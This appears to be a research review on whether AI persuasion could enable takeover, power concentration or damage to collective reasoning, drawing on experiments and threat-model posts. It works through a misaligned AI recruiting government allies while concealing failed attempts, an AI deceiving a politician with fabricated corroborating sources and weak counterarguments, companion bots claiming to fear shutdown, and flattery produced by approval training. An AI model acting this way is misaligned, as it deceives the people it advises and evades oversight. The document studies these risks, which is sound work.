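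The post answers that revolutions are common and that some dictators have kept power until they died. These examples show that takeovers are possible, but they are weak evidence of how often takeovers succeed, because people remember Lenin and forget most of those who tried something similar and ended up in prison. The post accepts that most people with such ambitions fail, and relies on the AI being able to try many times. How much repeated attempts help depends on what happens after each failure.

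### Fifty attempts

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose an AI wants an ally inside a government and has 50 possible targets, each with a 2% chance of being won over. If the attempts are independent and failed attempts have no consequences, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The AI therefore has about a 64% chance of winning at least one ally, even though it fails with almost everyone.

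Now suppose that each failure has a 10% chance of exposing and ending the campaign, perhaps because the target reports the conversation. Each attempt then has three possible results:

- The AI wins an ally, with a chance of 2%.
- The AI fails and someone exposes it, with a chance of 0.98 × 0.10, or 9.8%.
- The AI fails but nobody exposes it, so it tries again, with a chance of 88.2%.

The campaign continues until one of the first two results happens. The chance that it ends in success is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10), or about 17%. This formula allows any number of attempts, but stopping after 50 makes almost no difference because the campaign lasts eight or nine attempts on average.

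| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of winning an ally within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 30% | 6% |

Reporting can therefore protect people even if they are no better at resisting persuasion. The targets in the last row are as gullible as those in the first, but the AI's chance of success is about a tenth as high. This protection depends on somebody acting on the reports. If an official mentions a strange conversation to a colleague and both forget about it, the campaign continues.

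By the same numbers, the ability to make failed attempts look innocent may be more dangerous than greater persuasiveness. If the AI became twice as persuasive, with a 4% chance per target, its overall chance of success would rise from 17% to about 29%. If it stayed at 2% but only 1% of its failures led to exposure, its overall chance would rise to 52%. Experiments that measure only how many people change their minds would not detect this ability to hide failures.

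The assumption that attempts are independent may matter even more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI has found an approach that works on 20% of people, and a 90% chance that its approach works on nobody. The average chance per target is still 2%. But even if failures carry no penalty, 50 attempts now give only about a 10% chance of winning an ally, because the AI is probably repeating a method that will never work.

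Assuming independence can also understate the danger. Suppose the AI needs at least five allies. With 50 independent chances of 2% each, it succeeds only about 0.3% of the time. In the case where one approach works either on a fifth of people or on nobody, the AI succeeds almost 10% of the time, about thirty times as often. A shared weakness is therefore especially dangerous when an AI needs to win over a whole group, such as a committee whose members all rely on the same model for advice.

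### Rulers who can choose public opinion

A small group could use a superhuman AI to seize power, even if the AI had no goals of its own. Persuasion might help them recruit officers before a coup or convince everyone else that resistance was hopeless. It might also help an existing government stay in power by making its supporters more loyal and its opponents less trusting of one another.

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how rulers would shape public opinion if AI made that cheap. In each period, the rulers learn which of two policies suits them. To adopt that policy, they need the support of at least half the public, and they can pay to shift opinion. The cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10.

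Kunievsky proves that a single ruling group will either leave opinion alone or move it towards an even split, because a large majority is inconvenient for rulers who may change their minds. For example, suppose 58% of the public support a policy that the rulers like today but have a 50% chance of wanting to reverse next year. Suppose also that shifting opinion by some number of points costs the square of that number.

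Suppose 58% of the public supports today's policy, rulers have a 50% chance of needing to reverse it later, and the cost of shifting opinion is the square of the number of points moved. If the rulers wait, a reversal will mean moving opinion by 8 points at a cost of 64, so their expected cost is 32. If they instead move opinion by 4 points now, at a cost of 16, they keep a 54% majority for today's policy, and a reversal would cost another 16. Their expected total is then 16 + 8 = 24, so dividing the public in advance is cheaper. Kunievsky also shows that rulers move towards an even split faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

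The result changes in Kunievsky's second model, where two groups with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly divided public is easy for the next group to win over, so the current rulers may prefer to build a majority so large that their rivals will not pay to overturn it. If a policy is worth 100 units and costs are as before, the rivals will pay for a shift of up to 10 points, so a majority of more than 60% is safe. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter, they will pay for 20 points, and a majority must exceed 70% to be safe. At one twenty-fifth of the cost, they will pay for 50 points, and even a unanimous public is not safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, very cheap persuasion leads both groups to move the public back towards an even split.

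The model shows what rulers might want, but gives no evidence that AI can provide it. Kunievsky assumes that rulers can buy changes in opinion at a known price, and leaves open whether their aims are good or selfish. "Polarization" here means only an even split in opinion, and doesn't include hostility between the sides. The model also assumes that the public decides every policy, which leaves out a ruler who can ignore the public and needs to persuade only the army.

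Cheap persuasion might also spread power more widely. Clark quotes Hackenburg and colleagues, who say that powerful groups might use persuasive AI to gain more influence, or that it might help small charities, local activists and people who represent themselves in court compete with richer opponents. If everyone has the same tools, much of the effect could cancel out.

This would require people to hear both sides and the tools to be equally good. Kokotajlo expected the tools to be unequal, since larger ideological movements would have more money and more data about their members. He predicted fewer and stronger ideologies, each with fewer breakaway groups. A company that runs a popular chatbot would have a simpler advantage, because it already has its users' attention.

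Clark points out that leaving persuasive AI to the market would probably make advertising much more effective, with some harmful side effects. But if only governments could use it, authoritarian ones might use it to stay in power. A rule that limits persuasive AI therefore has to address who is exempt.

Power can also become concentrated without anyone planning to seize it. In a podcast interview recorded by Qureshi in December 2025, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar warned that a small elite could gain effective control over the world's political and economic decisions. Hadshar said this could happen through gradual changes as well as through the military coups that many people who worry about it have in mind. Hadshar's preferred remedies include AI tools that help people make sense of the world, and giving several branches of government access to the best AI. Both would help people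 outside the elite understand what was happening while they could still object.

### A society that reasons too badly

Persuasion could also do lasting damage without giving anyone more power. Linch suggests that people might come to believe false things that make them worse at handling the arrival of superhuman AI, or become fixed in preferences they would have given up after thinking more carefully. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise list "epistemic disruption" as a separate challenge from AI takeover, value lock-in and the concentration of power.

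Ordinary companies, parties and activists might each use AI to win their own arguments, and together make it much harder to settle any question. This route requires the least from AI, because no single system has to outwit a government. It also doesn't require anyone to keep a plot secret. For example, ten groups might each spend a little money on persuasive messages about whether a new model is safe. Some of the groups may be right, but a minister who can no longer tell which experts are independent may put off the decision.

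A decline in collective judgment is also the hardest route to investigate. Unlike a coup, which has a date and conspirators, it would be gradual, and people would disagree about whether it was happening. A researcher could compare how long governments take to respond to known risks before and after persuasive AI becomes common. But AI would be changing the risks, the economy and the news at the same time, so it would be hard to tell whether persuasion had caused a delay.

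AI could instead improve collective judgment. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which talking with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. If AI systems mostly argue for true conclusions, better persuasion might help the truth spread. Kokotajlo considered this possible but unlikely, because he saw no sign that two decades of widespread internet use had helped in this way. He thought it might work in some areas if people set good rules for the debate.

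Even an aligned AI could sincerely argue for a mistaken answer to a moral question, and its skill would make the mistake harder to resist. Nobody can test a theory of which beings deserve moral consideration, or how much future generations matter, the way engineers test a bridge. If a trusted AI honestly persuaded governments of the wrong theory, and they built it into institutions that lasted for centuries, the result could be very bad.

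## The case that trust and dependence matter more than argument

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that AI will influence people mainly because it is useful, always present and nearly always right. The paper rejects the comparison to a salesperson, who has to talk customers into something they may not want. Once AI does most office work better than people, following its advice will usually be in their interest, so it will seldom need to argue. On this view, the danger lies in the few cases where its advice is false.

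### A politician and an AI adviser

One writer who has run role-playing exercises based on *AI 2027* thinks most players underestimate how persuasive the AIs would be. In the writer's main example, an AI outperforms humans at every job they can do remotely and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. It also aims to deceive people, perhaps because a foreign state tampered with its training. Nobody has prepared any safeguards.

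A busy politician has relied on this AI for some time. The politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician's approval rating collapsed. The AI spent hours helping to limit the damage. The politician has learned to listen when the AI objects.

Now the AI falsely claims that one of the politician's longtime human advisers is secretly undermining them. Over the next month, other sources seem to confirm it. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been away a lot and has left much of his work to his own AI. A think tank report includes graphs, fabricated by an AI, that show his foreign policy advice was consistently poor. Emails from voters, some of them written by AI, demand action on the issue he said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence against the accusation, the AI supplies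 the weakest counterarguments it can find.

The sources look independent, which makes them far more convincing than they should be. Suppose the politician starts out 5% confident that the adviser is disloyal, and each report is twice as likely to appear if the adviser is disloyal as if he is loyal. Six independent reports would justify about 77% confidence. If all six come from the same AI, they justify no more confidence than a single report would, which is about 10%.

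The politician could check everything the AI says, but rivals who trust their own AIs would move faster. Checking 200 recommendations a year at three hours each would take 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks. Checking only decisions that are hard to reverse, such as dismissing an adviser, would take far less time. But in the example, the politician does think hard about dismissing the adviser and still has only the evidence that the AI selected, so a check would have to use people or records outside the AI's reach.

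A competing AI could expose the lie if its goals led it to and it had access to the evidence, but the politician might treat the disagreement as one of the mistakes that AIs sometimes make. The post also predicts that a person who came to the politician's office to protest would count as one voice against many. It compares this with tobacco executives, who claimed for years that smoking was safe. The comparison is weak, because the executives profited from what they said, while the politician would lose a good adviser. The adviser also has a long record of his own. The story is more convincing for claims about people and events that the politician has never dealt with directly.

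### Persuasion or untrustworthy advice

A commenter on the post objected that AIs would be much like today's technical advisers. Those advisers often have biases, such as exaggerating the threats their own field studies, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little. This causes problems, but it has not destroyed any democracies. The commenter expected AI to be similar unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to their advisers on almost everything. In that case, the task would be to build trustworthy AI advisers, and "persuasion" was the wrong name for that task.

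The author replied that the AI might not need to be especially good at persuasion. But unlike a human adviser, it could advise many decision-makers at once, and it would do much of the thinking they now do themselves, including summarising documents and judging whether other people's claims are true. A politician with a biased human adviser can still read the original report or talk to someone who disagrees. If the AI summarises the report and assesses the critic's claims, both checks depend on the AI.

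The author and the commenter had partly been thinking of different AI systems. The author had in mind systems between *AI 2027*'s Agent-4 and Agent-5, while the commenter usually thinks about the weaker ones between Agent-3 and Agent-4. The commenter then agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to the stronger systems on every strategic question, but still thought it odd to call this persuasion.

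The choice of name matters because each name suggests different remedies. If the problem is persuasion, developers should measure how well their models change people's minds and limit that ability. In the politician's case this would achieve little, since a dull, plain-spoken AI with the same record and the same control over summaries would probably get the same result. If the problem is untrustworthy advice, developers should train models to be honest, and officials should have a second source of advice that doesn't depend on the first.

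Honesty training would also have to cover what an AI leaves out. A summary can omit the best counterargument even if every sentence in it is true, so a test that checks sentences one at a time would miss the deception. The politician's problem is better described as "untrustworthy advice". That description fits less well when an AI contacts strangers who have no reason to trust it, and limits on persuasive skill make more sense in those cases.

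### What a good record does

Lange's argument for deferring to a reliable adviser fails if the adviser is honest until the one decision that matters. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, created a small version of this situation. In the third of four experiments, 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice from an AI on five of them. The AI was right about the first four for some students and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of.

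Some students held a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a line stating its answer. Among students who learned the correct answer after each question, these shares switched to the AI's false answer at the end:

| Form of advice | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Answer only | 25% | 6% |

A good record made the AI roughly three or four times as successful at persuading people, and so did being able to hold a conversation. The first result supports the view that trust matters. The second counts against the view that argument hardly matters, because with an equally good record, an AI that could only state its answer persuaded far fewer people than one that could explain it.

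When students did not learn the correct answers, the AI's record made no clear difference. In conversations, the AI persuaded 38% of students after four correct answers and 48% after four wrong ones, a gap that could easily be chance. This is worrying for politicians, who may wait years to find out whether foreign policy advice was good, and may never be sure.

People also trusted the AI sooner than the story of the politician suggests. Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Among participants whose adviser was right half the time, 74% of those who disagreed with the AI on the first question adopted its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers. These participants had not yet seen how accurate their adviser was. People mostly seem to have trusted the AI from the start and withdrawn that trust if they saw it make mistakes. But these were short quizzes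 with little at stake, and people may be more careful about decisions that affect their jobs.

People can also rate an adviser highly and then ignore its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking with an AI or another person, or without any advice. They judged the AI advisers more trustworthy and more convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the groups.

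*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) found more sign of influence on behaviour in a trial with 2,302 British adults. Participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 76% said they had followed its advice, as did about 60% of a control group who had only chatted about their hobbies, a difference of 16 points. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. But these results are self-reported, and some participants may have done what they already intended to do.

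Evidence about officials is mostly anecdotal. The post on misaligned AIs mentions that in January 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans to put leading AI models on every Pentagon network. It also quotes an American general saying that "Chat and I" had become "really close lately". A commenter adds that British police banned an Israeli football club's fans from a match partly because an AI had invented an earlier visit by the club. These cases show that officials use AI and sometimes fail to check it, but not how often its advice changes an important decision.

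### Barnes's two bots

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes described two products that could gain this kind of trust from ordinary people. She called both "moderately competent persuasion", a lower standard than her test in which people come to trust an AI they know may be lying.

A companion bot is an AI character designed for one person, who can talk to it as much as they like. After some months, there is about a 50% chance that the person has formed an emotional bond with the bot and wants to keep talking to it. If so, it influences their opinions roughly as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever controls the bot can choose which opinions it promotes.

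An assistant bot wins trust by giving correct and relevant information about daily life, where its user can see whether it is right, and by generally sounding wise. There is about a 50% chance that the user comes to consider it more reliable than their friends on questions where they can't tell who is right. The user lets it filter what they read, for instance by summarising the news, and finds it hard to switch to another product.

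An assistant's influence depends on people carrying their trust from questions they can check to questions they can't. Someone may learn over a year that an assistant is excellent at train times, recipes and tax forms, and then believe its account of a war. Its accuracy on everyday questions is some evidence that its account of the war is accurate too, but the developer may have had good data for training it on tax forms and only users' approval for training it on the war.

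Barnes gave each bot a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could plan over long periods. She put the chance for the harder test at 15%. One reason for the difference is that evolution should have made people resistant to quick manipulation by strangers, but people let friends and partners influence them. A bot can also spend as much time with each person as they like, and it doesn't need to change anyone's mind permanently if it can keep them coming back before the effect of the last conversation wears off.

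Barnes's deeper worry is that such bots could lock in people's values even if developers had solved alignment in the narrow sense. For example, parents might ask for a tutor that teaches their children the family's politics. Many might want one, since Barnes cites a finding that around 40% of Americans in 2016 would have been upset if their child had married a supporter of the other party. Families with different politics would do the same, and each family would then have a reason to keep its children away from everyone else's AI, for fear that it would manipulate them. The AIs all do what they are told, but the children are much less likely to hear a good argument against their parents' beliefs.

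Training AI to be truthful would help, but Barnes thinks even careful attempts would tend to build in today's assumptions, because somebody has to decide what counts as true. Honest assistants can filter out later manipulation if people adopt them first, but if manipulative ones spread first, the people who control them could take over any effort to certify which AIs are honest.

Families, churches and schools have always tried to pass on their values, and AI might not do it much better. In Barnes's own central scenario for ten years from now, AI tutors in authoritarian countries are hardly more effective at indoctrination than existing schools. Permanent lock-in would require them to be much more effective than schools for generations.

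### Flattery that nobody intended

Developers often show people a model's answers, ask which they prefer, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with their sister and asks who was right. If users approve of 70% of answers that take their side, and 50% of equally well-written answers that take the sister's side, training will push the model towards taking the user's side. This will happen even if the sister is right in half of all such quarrels, because the approval score doesn't measure who was right.

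The same process can affect politics. Barnes expected assistants to get the most approval for giving strong arguments for the user's position and weak versions of the opposing arguments. She also noted that asking people whether an explanation convinced them is much cheaper than paying an expert to check whether it is correct.

Users are unlikely to correct the problem themselves. In a study in *Science*, Stanford computer scientists found that chatbots often affirmed what users had done, even when it was harmful or illegal (summarised in Stanford, 2026). Users became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, yet they still preferred the agreeable AI. Training chatbots on these preferences would make the flattery worse.

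Flattery also seems to make people turn to AI more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with either a flattering AI or a neutral one. People normally preferred to ask close friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI. The weaker preference was associated with feeling understood by the AI, not with becoming more certain. In the politician's case, by contrast, the AI gains trust by being right.

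Flattery may help when an AI is trying to persuade. Of the strategies Jones and colleagues looked for in their transcripts, flattering the listener was most strongly associated with success. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may only have been more common in conversations that were already going well.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

Gausen (2025), who works at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI systems, distinguishes persuasion from relationship-seeking in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*. Relationship-seeking means behaving in ways that encourage people to treat an AI as a social partner. An AI can combine the two by using the rapport it has built, or what it has learned about someone, to persuade them.

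In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the institute and the University of Oxford, studied the relationship side on its own. They made five versions of the language model Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Adjusting the model's internal activity directly let them vary the warmth in even steps. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions and talked about themselves. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal matters and others about British policy.

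The study measured attachment in four ways, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Measure | What it covers | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points |
| Reliance | Wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, or using its advice or information | 2.7 points |
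| Self-disclosure | Comfort with sharing personal information | 2.5 points |

Reliance is the closest of these to deference, and warmth changed it only slightly. Discussing personal matters instead of policy had a larger effect, raising reliance by 8.6 points. Participants did not find the warm versions more helpful.

Participants grew more attached over time, even as warmth became less appealing to them. They rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth by the researchers' measure.

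To avoid relying only on questionnaires, the researchers also let participants choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. 44% did, about twice the rate among people in a separate study who had talked with the AI only once. The warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones on average, so the goodbyes may partly reflect a month of habit and politeness.

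Many people already use AI in this way. Before the trial, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, so rules covering only companion apps would miss most of this use. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that after a week of asking chatbots for advice, participants felt more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend or an expert.

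None of this proves that attached users adopt an AI's opinions. People often love relatives whose politics they reject, and someone may enjoy talking to a chatbot every evening without changing how they vote. Kirk and colleagues do report changes in belief, but those beliefs are about AI itself. To test whether attachment makes people easier to persuade, researchers could randomly assign them to warmer or less warm versions of a chatbot, let the relationships develop for a few months, and then have every version argue for the same claim. If the warmer versions changed more minds, attachment would be a route to persuasion as well as a possible harm in itself.

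Beliefs about AI could still matter a great deal. After four weeks, people who had used the warm versions scored about 5 points higher than the others on a scale measuring belief that AI really is conscious, although most participants still thought it was not. In her pessimistic scenario, Barnes imagined companies fighting regulation with companion bots that claim to users to fear being modified or shut down. An attached user who believed this might oppose a shutdown without changing their mind about any other political question.

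## The case that people and societies are hard to persuade

Simon doubts that persuasive chatbots will have much influence on society, because arguing well is easier than first getting somebody's attention and then changing a view they may have held for years.

### Attention is scarce

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that an AI campaign would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI makes the conversation very cheap, but the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, so the total falls by only about a quarter to a half.

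Experiments get people to engage with the AI by paying them. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, notes that nobody knows whether people would engage in the same way without the payment. Tadepalli calls these experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention and trust the AI by default. When people are free to refuse, most do. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. If each of those 73 moved by 10 points, average opinion among the 8,000 would move by less than a tenth of a point.

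A company that runs a popular chatbot has less trouble reaching people, because its users come to it. In a survey of 2,499 people, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that up to 13% of eligible UK voters had used AI to look for political information in the week before the 2024 election. The company could try to slip its own views into the chatbot's answers.

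*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested covert persuasion with 3,160 people on a specially built chatbot platform. For some participants, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the topic could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved other participants by 0.36, about ten times as much. Even a company that has people's attention for weeks may therefore shift their views very little unless it argues openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers.

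### Settled views are harder to move

The best evidence on settled views comes from American election campaigns. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters by mail, by phone or in person, and researchers compared those voters with others who were not contacted. The best estimate of the effect of contact on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. There was less evidence on television and online advertising, but it suggested the same result.

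Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that, by election day, voters have already heard the arguments in the news and kept the ones they care about. For most of them, the party label next to a candidate's name decides their vote. The exceptions fit this explanation. Contact many months before an election changed people's preferences, but the effect faded before they voted, and the same methods usually had no effect close to election day. Contact also worked in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by.

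Campaigns in general elections could sometimes find persuadable voters, but only with a lot of work. The canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to see who responded. *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state, choosing voters this way won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them by polls and intuition.

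Chatbots may be better than canvassers at persuading people. In later survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven recent models, Chen, Kalla and Le found that chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). On whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower college fees, chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. But videos don't seem to move votes by anything like 13.5 points in real elections, since they would then decide most close contests. The survey measured opinions immediately, about a policy rather than a candidate, and nobody argued the other side. If chatbots lose as much of their effect outside surveys as videos seem to, they could be more persuasive than videos and still change very few votes.

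The finding of zero persuasive effect applies where people know the arguments and have a party to follow. A minister deciding whether to let a new AI system run part of the power grid may have neither, because the question is new, the parties have no position on it, and few people have made the opposing case. That decision looks more like a ballot measure than a general election, so the sceptics' best evidence is weaker for the decisions that matter most in strategy for transformative AI.

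### What evolution should have prevented

Suppose a certain sequence of words made almost anyone hand over their food. Somebody would have discovered it thousands of generations ago, and others would have copied it. People who could resist it would have kept their food and left more children. By this argument, any trick that was easy to find and harmful to its victims should have stopped working long ago, so an AI would have to rely on tricks that are hard to find or that no human has been able to use.

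The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a more careful version of this case in *Not Born Yesterday*. He argues that people judge what they hear with mechanisms of "open vigilance", which let them accept useful messages and guard against harmful ones. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he says our ancestors probably started out more like chimpanzees, which usually ignore someone pointing to where a thing is. On his account, humans became more open to communication over time, rather than starting out gullible and slowly becoming more suspicious. They could safely listen more only because they could check what they heard. If listening had harmed them on average, they would have evolved to stop.

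Mercier says that in nearly all experiments, a good argument or a trusted authority moves beliefs in the sensible direction, though often not very far, so he does not think people are stubborn. Even many conspiracy theorists reconsider when they get a clear explanation that deals with their belief directly, according to Boissin, who studied their conversations with AI and spoke to PsyPost for *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

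This seems to conflict with the campaign experiments, but those voters had probably heard the arguments before. Few conspiracy theorists have met someone with a detailed answer to their particular evidence. As Boissin notes, such answers are hard to produce in everyday life, but AI can produce them in seconds. The evidence that people are hard to persuade therefore applies more to an AI that repeats familiar arguments than to one that finds new ones.

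Vigilant people also believe some falsehoods. The philosopher Adina Roskies told Scientific American that "people are swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy", and LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate. Mercier claims only that people reject "most harmful messages" (quoted in New York Journal of Books' *Not Born Yesterday*). Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people are not gullible but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

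The evolutionary argument is about averages, so it leaves room for deception. Suppose an adviser gives someone forty useful tips that each bring 1 unit of benefit, then one false tip that does 10 units of harm. The listener is still 30 units ahead, so evolution would favour listening. In the past, a betrayal like this could ruin a family or a tribe. If the adviser is an AI and the listener is a government, one false tip could do harm that far outweighs the benefit of all the good advice.

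Vigilance against deception also does not stop the honest method Binder describes, in which an AI finds something that benefits both itself and the listener. Listeners would usually be right to accept such an offer, but accepting many of them could still give the AI a lot of influence.

### Relationships that evolution did not prepare people for

Long relationships with AI are the hardest case for the evolutionary argument. Mercier gives the example of gazelles that jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. The jumping signals to the dogs that the gazelle could outrun them, and they can rely on the signal because a sick or injured gazelle can't jump like that.

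Human friendship may work in a similar way. Somebody who listens to you every evening for a year has given up time they could have spent with other people, which is good evidence that they care about you. An AI gives up little by listening to you, because it can spend those hours with millions of people at once. You may still respond to it as you would to a friend. Burtell and Woodside expected in 2023 that AI would become more human-like and gain persuasive power by forming ongoing relationships with its users.

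There is limited evidence on whether people who are attached to a chatbot are easier for it to persuade. The month-long British trial of warm and cold chatbots did not test this. The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion comes closer to testing it, and its results support the sceptics. But the chatbot in that experiment hid its purpose, and the experiment was not designed to make people fond of the chatbot. Nobody has shown what happens when a chatbot companion openly asks for something from a person who has loved it for a year.

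Mercier's optimism also depends on people having reliable sources. He thinks most people judge a plausible news story by where it comes from, so large amounts of AI-written junk should not matter much while newspapers and knowledgeable colleagues remain trustworthy. If they stopped being reliable, he says, "everything stops working". He doubts that AI will make journalism unreliable, since reporters can still talk to people and check their sources. But an AI assistant might replace newspapers and colleagues for many users, and their vigilance would then depend on how well they could judge the assistant.

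People can also become too suspicious. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier, worried that convincing fakes would make people give up on learning what is going on, an effect that some governments have sought among their own citizens. Mercier replied that this works only where trust is already low. Simon considers a loss of trust in institutions a more serious danger than AI swinging elections. Losing that trust would make people harder to persuade, including when someone needs to warn them about a real threat.

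### An assistant that works like a spam filter

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described a technical defence in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He expects people to deal with the digital world through personal AI assistants. If a Russian AI tried to sway American voters, it would have to talk to their assistants first, and these would block it as a spam filter blocks junk email. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, break his argument into four premises:

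- The assistant will be at least as smart as the AI trying to persuade its user.
- It will block the attempt before the user sees it.
- New technologies have always led to countermeasures.
- Breakthroughs in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

The filter gives no protection if the assistant itself is doing the persuading. A spam filter that hid a politician's emails might go unnoticed for months, because users rarely look at what it removes. LeCun considers a few companies controlling people's information a much bigger danger than anything else about AI, and wants open-source models so that people can choose assistants with different values. That choice would help against a company with a political agenda, but less against a fault that users like, such as flattery.

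Influence can also bypass the filter through other people, as with the politician in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. A minister's assistant might block a misleading message, but the minister might later hear it from a trusted colleague who believed it.

The premise about breakthroughs fails if one developer has a far better model than everyone else for even a few months, and people who can't afford a good assistant would be exposed for longer. The weakness in the argument from history is that countermeasures usually come after some damage. Spam filters could improve because each missed scam harmed few people and gave engineers another example. If an AI gained lasting power the first time it succeeded, engineers could not use that failure to improve their defenses. Koçak and colleagues find that LeCun and the AI safety researcher Roman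 Yampolskiy disagree on these same two points, how fast AI abilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

Another hope is that rival persuaders will neutralise one another. Broockman, quoted by Winsome Marketing, guessed that "it would cancel out" if both sides used AI.

His earlier work with Kalla supports this less than it might seem to. Contacting voters had no average effect, and because they chose the voters at random, an opposing campaign could not have caused that result by replying only to those contacted. But they cite research showing that hearing both sides limits attempts to change people's views by drawing attention to a single consideration.

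Equally persuasive AI campaigns on opposite sides cancel out only if they reach roughly the same number of people. If one side's AI talks to 40% of voters and moves them by 8 points, while its rival's talks to 10% and moves them by 8 points the other way, average opinion shifts by 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4 points. Even with equal reach, the campaigns can divide the public if each person hears only one side. When half the public moves 8 points one way and half moves 8 points the other way, the average stays the same, but the two halves end up 16 points further apart.

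False claims create a further imbalance when they take less effort to make than to refute. AI can reduce the effort of both, but it doesn't give readers more time. If a chatbot makes ten false claims that take a minute to read in total, and each rebuttal takes another minute, the full reply would take ten minutes to read, and many readers would stop after two. Human opponents are at a particular disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that coached experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

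### Labels and warnings

The simplest defence is to tell people they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this on 1,500 British adults, each of whom discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot working for a campaign. Participants moved 12.6 points towards the campaign's position without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. They moved 6.3 points when they saw both the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

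The label gave people no new information, since 98% or 99% of every group knew that they had talked to an AI. About 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Labels on written arguments had no clear effect either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of participants who saw a label naming an AI or human author believed it, but the label did not significantly change how much the messages shifted their views. Some studies in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) suggest that labels do reduce persuasion. In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI, though people can still be influenced by an argument they judge to be weak.

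A general warning is more practical than a card with the chatbot's instructions, because it does not rely on the campaign to reveal them honestly. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people before a conversation that developers and users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side. They ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one on housing and the other on 15 political topics. Without a warning, participants moved by about 8.4 points on average. Warnings cut that change by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the AI would take made no clear difference.

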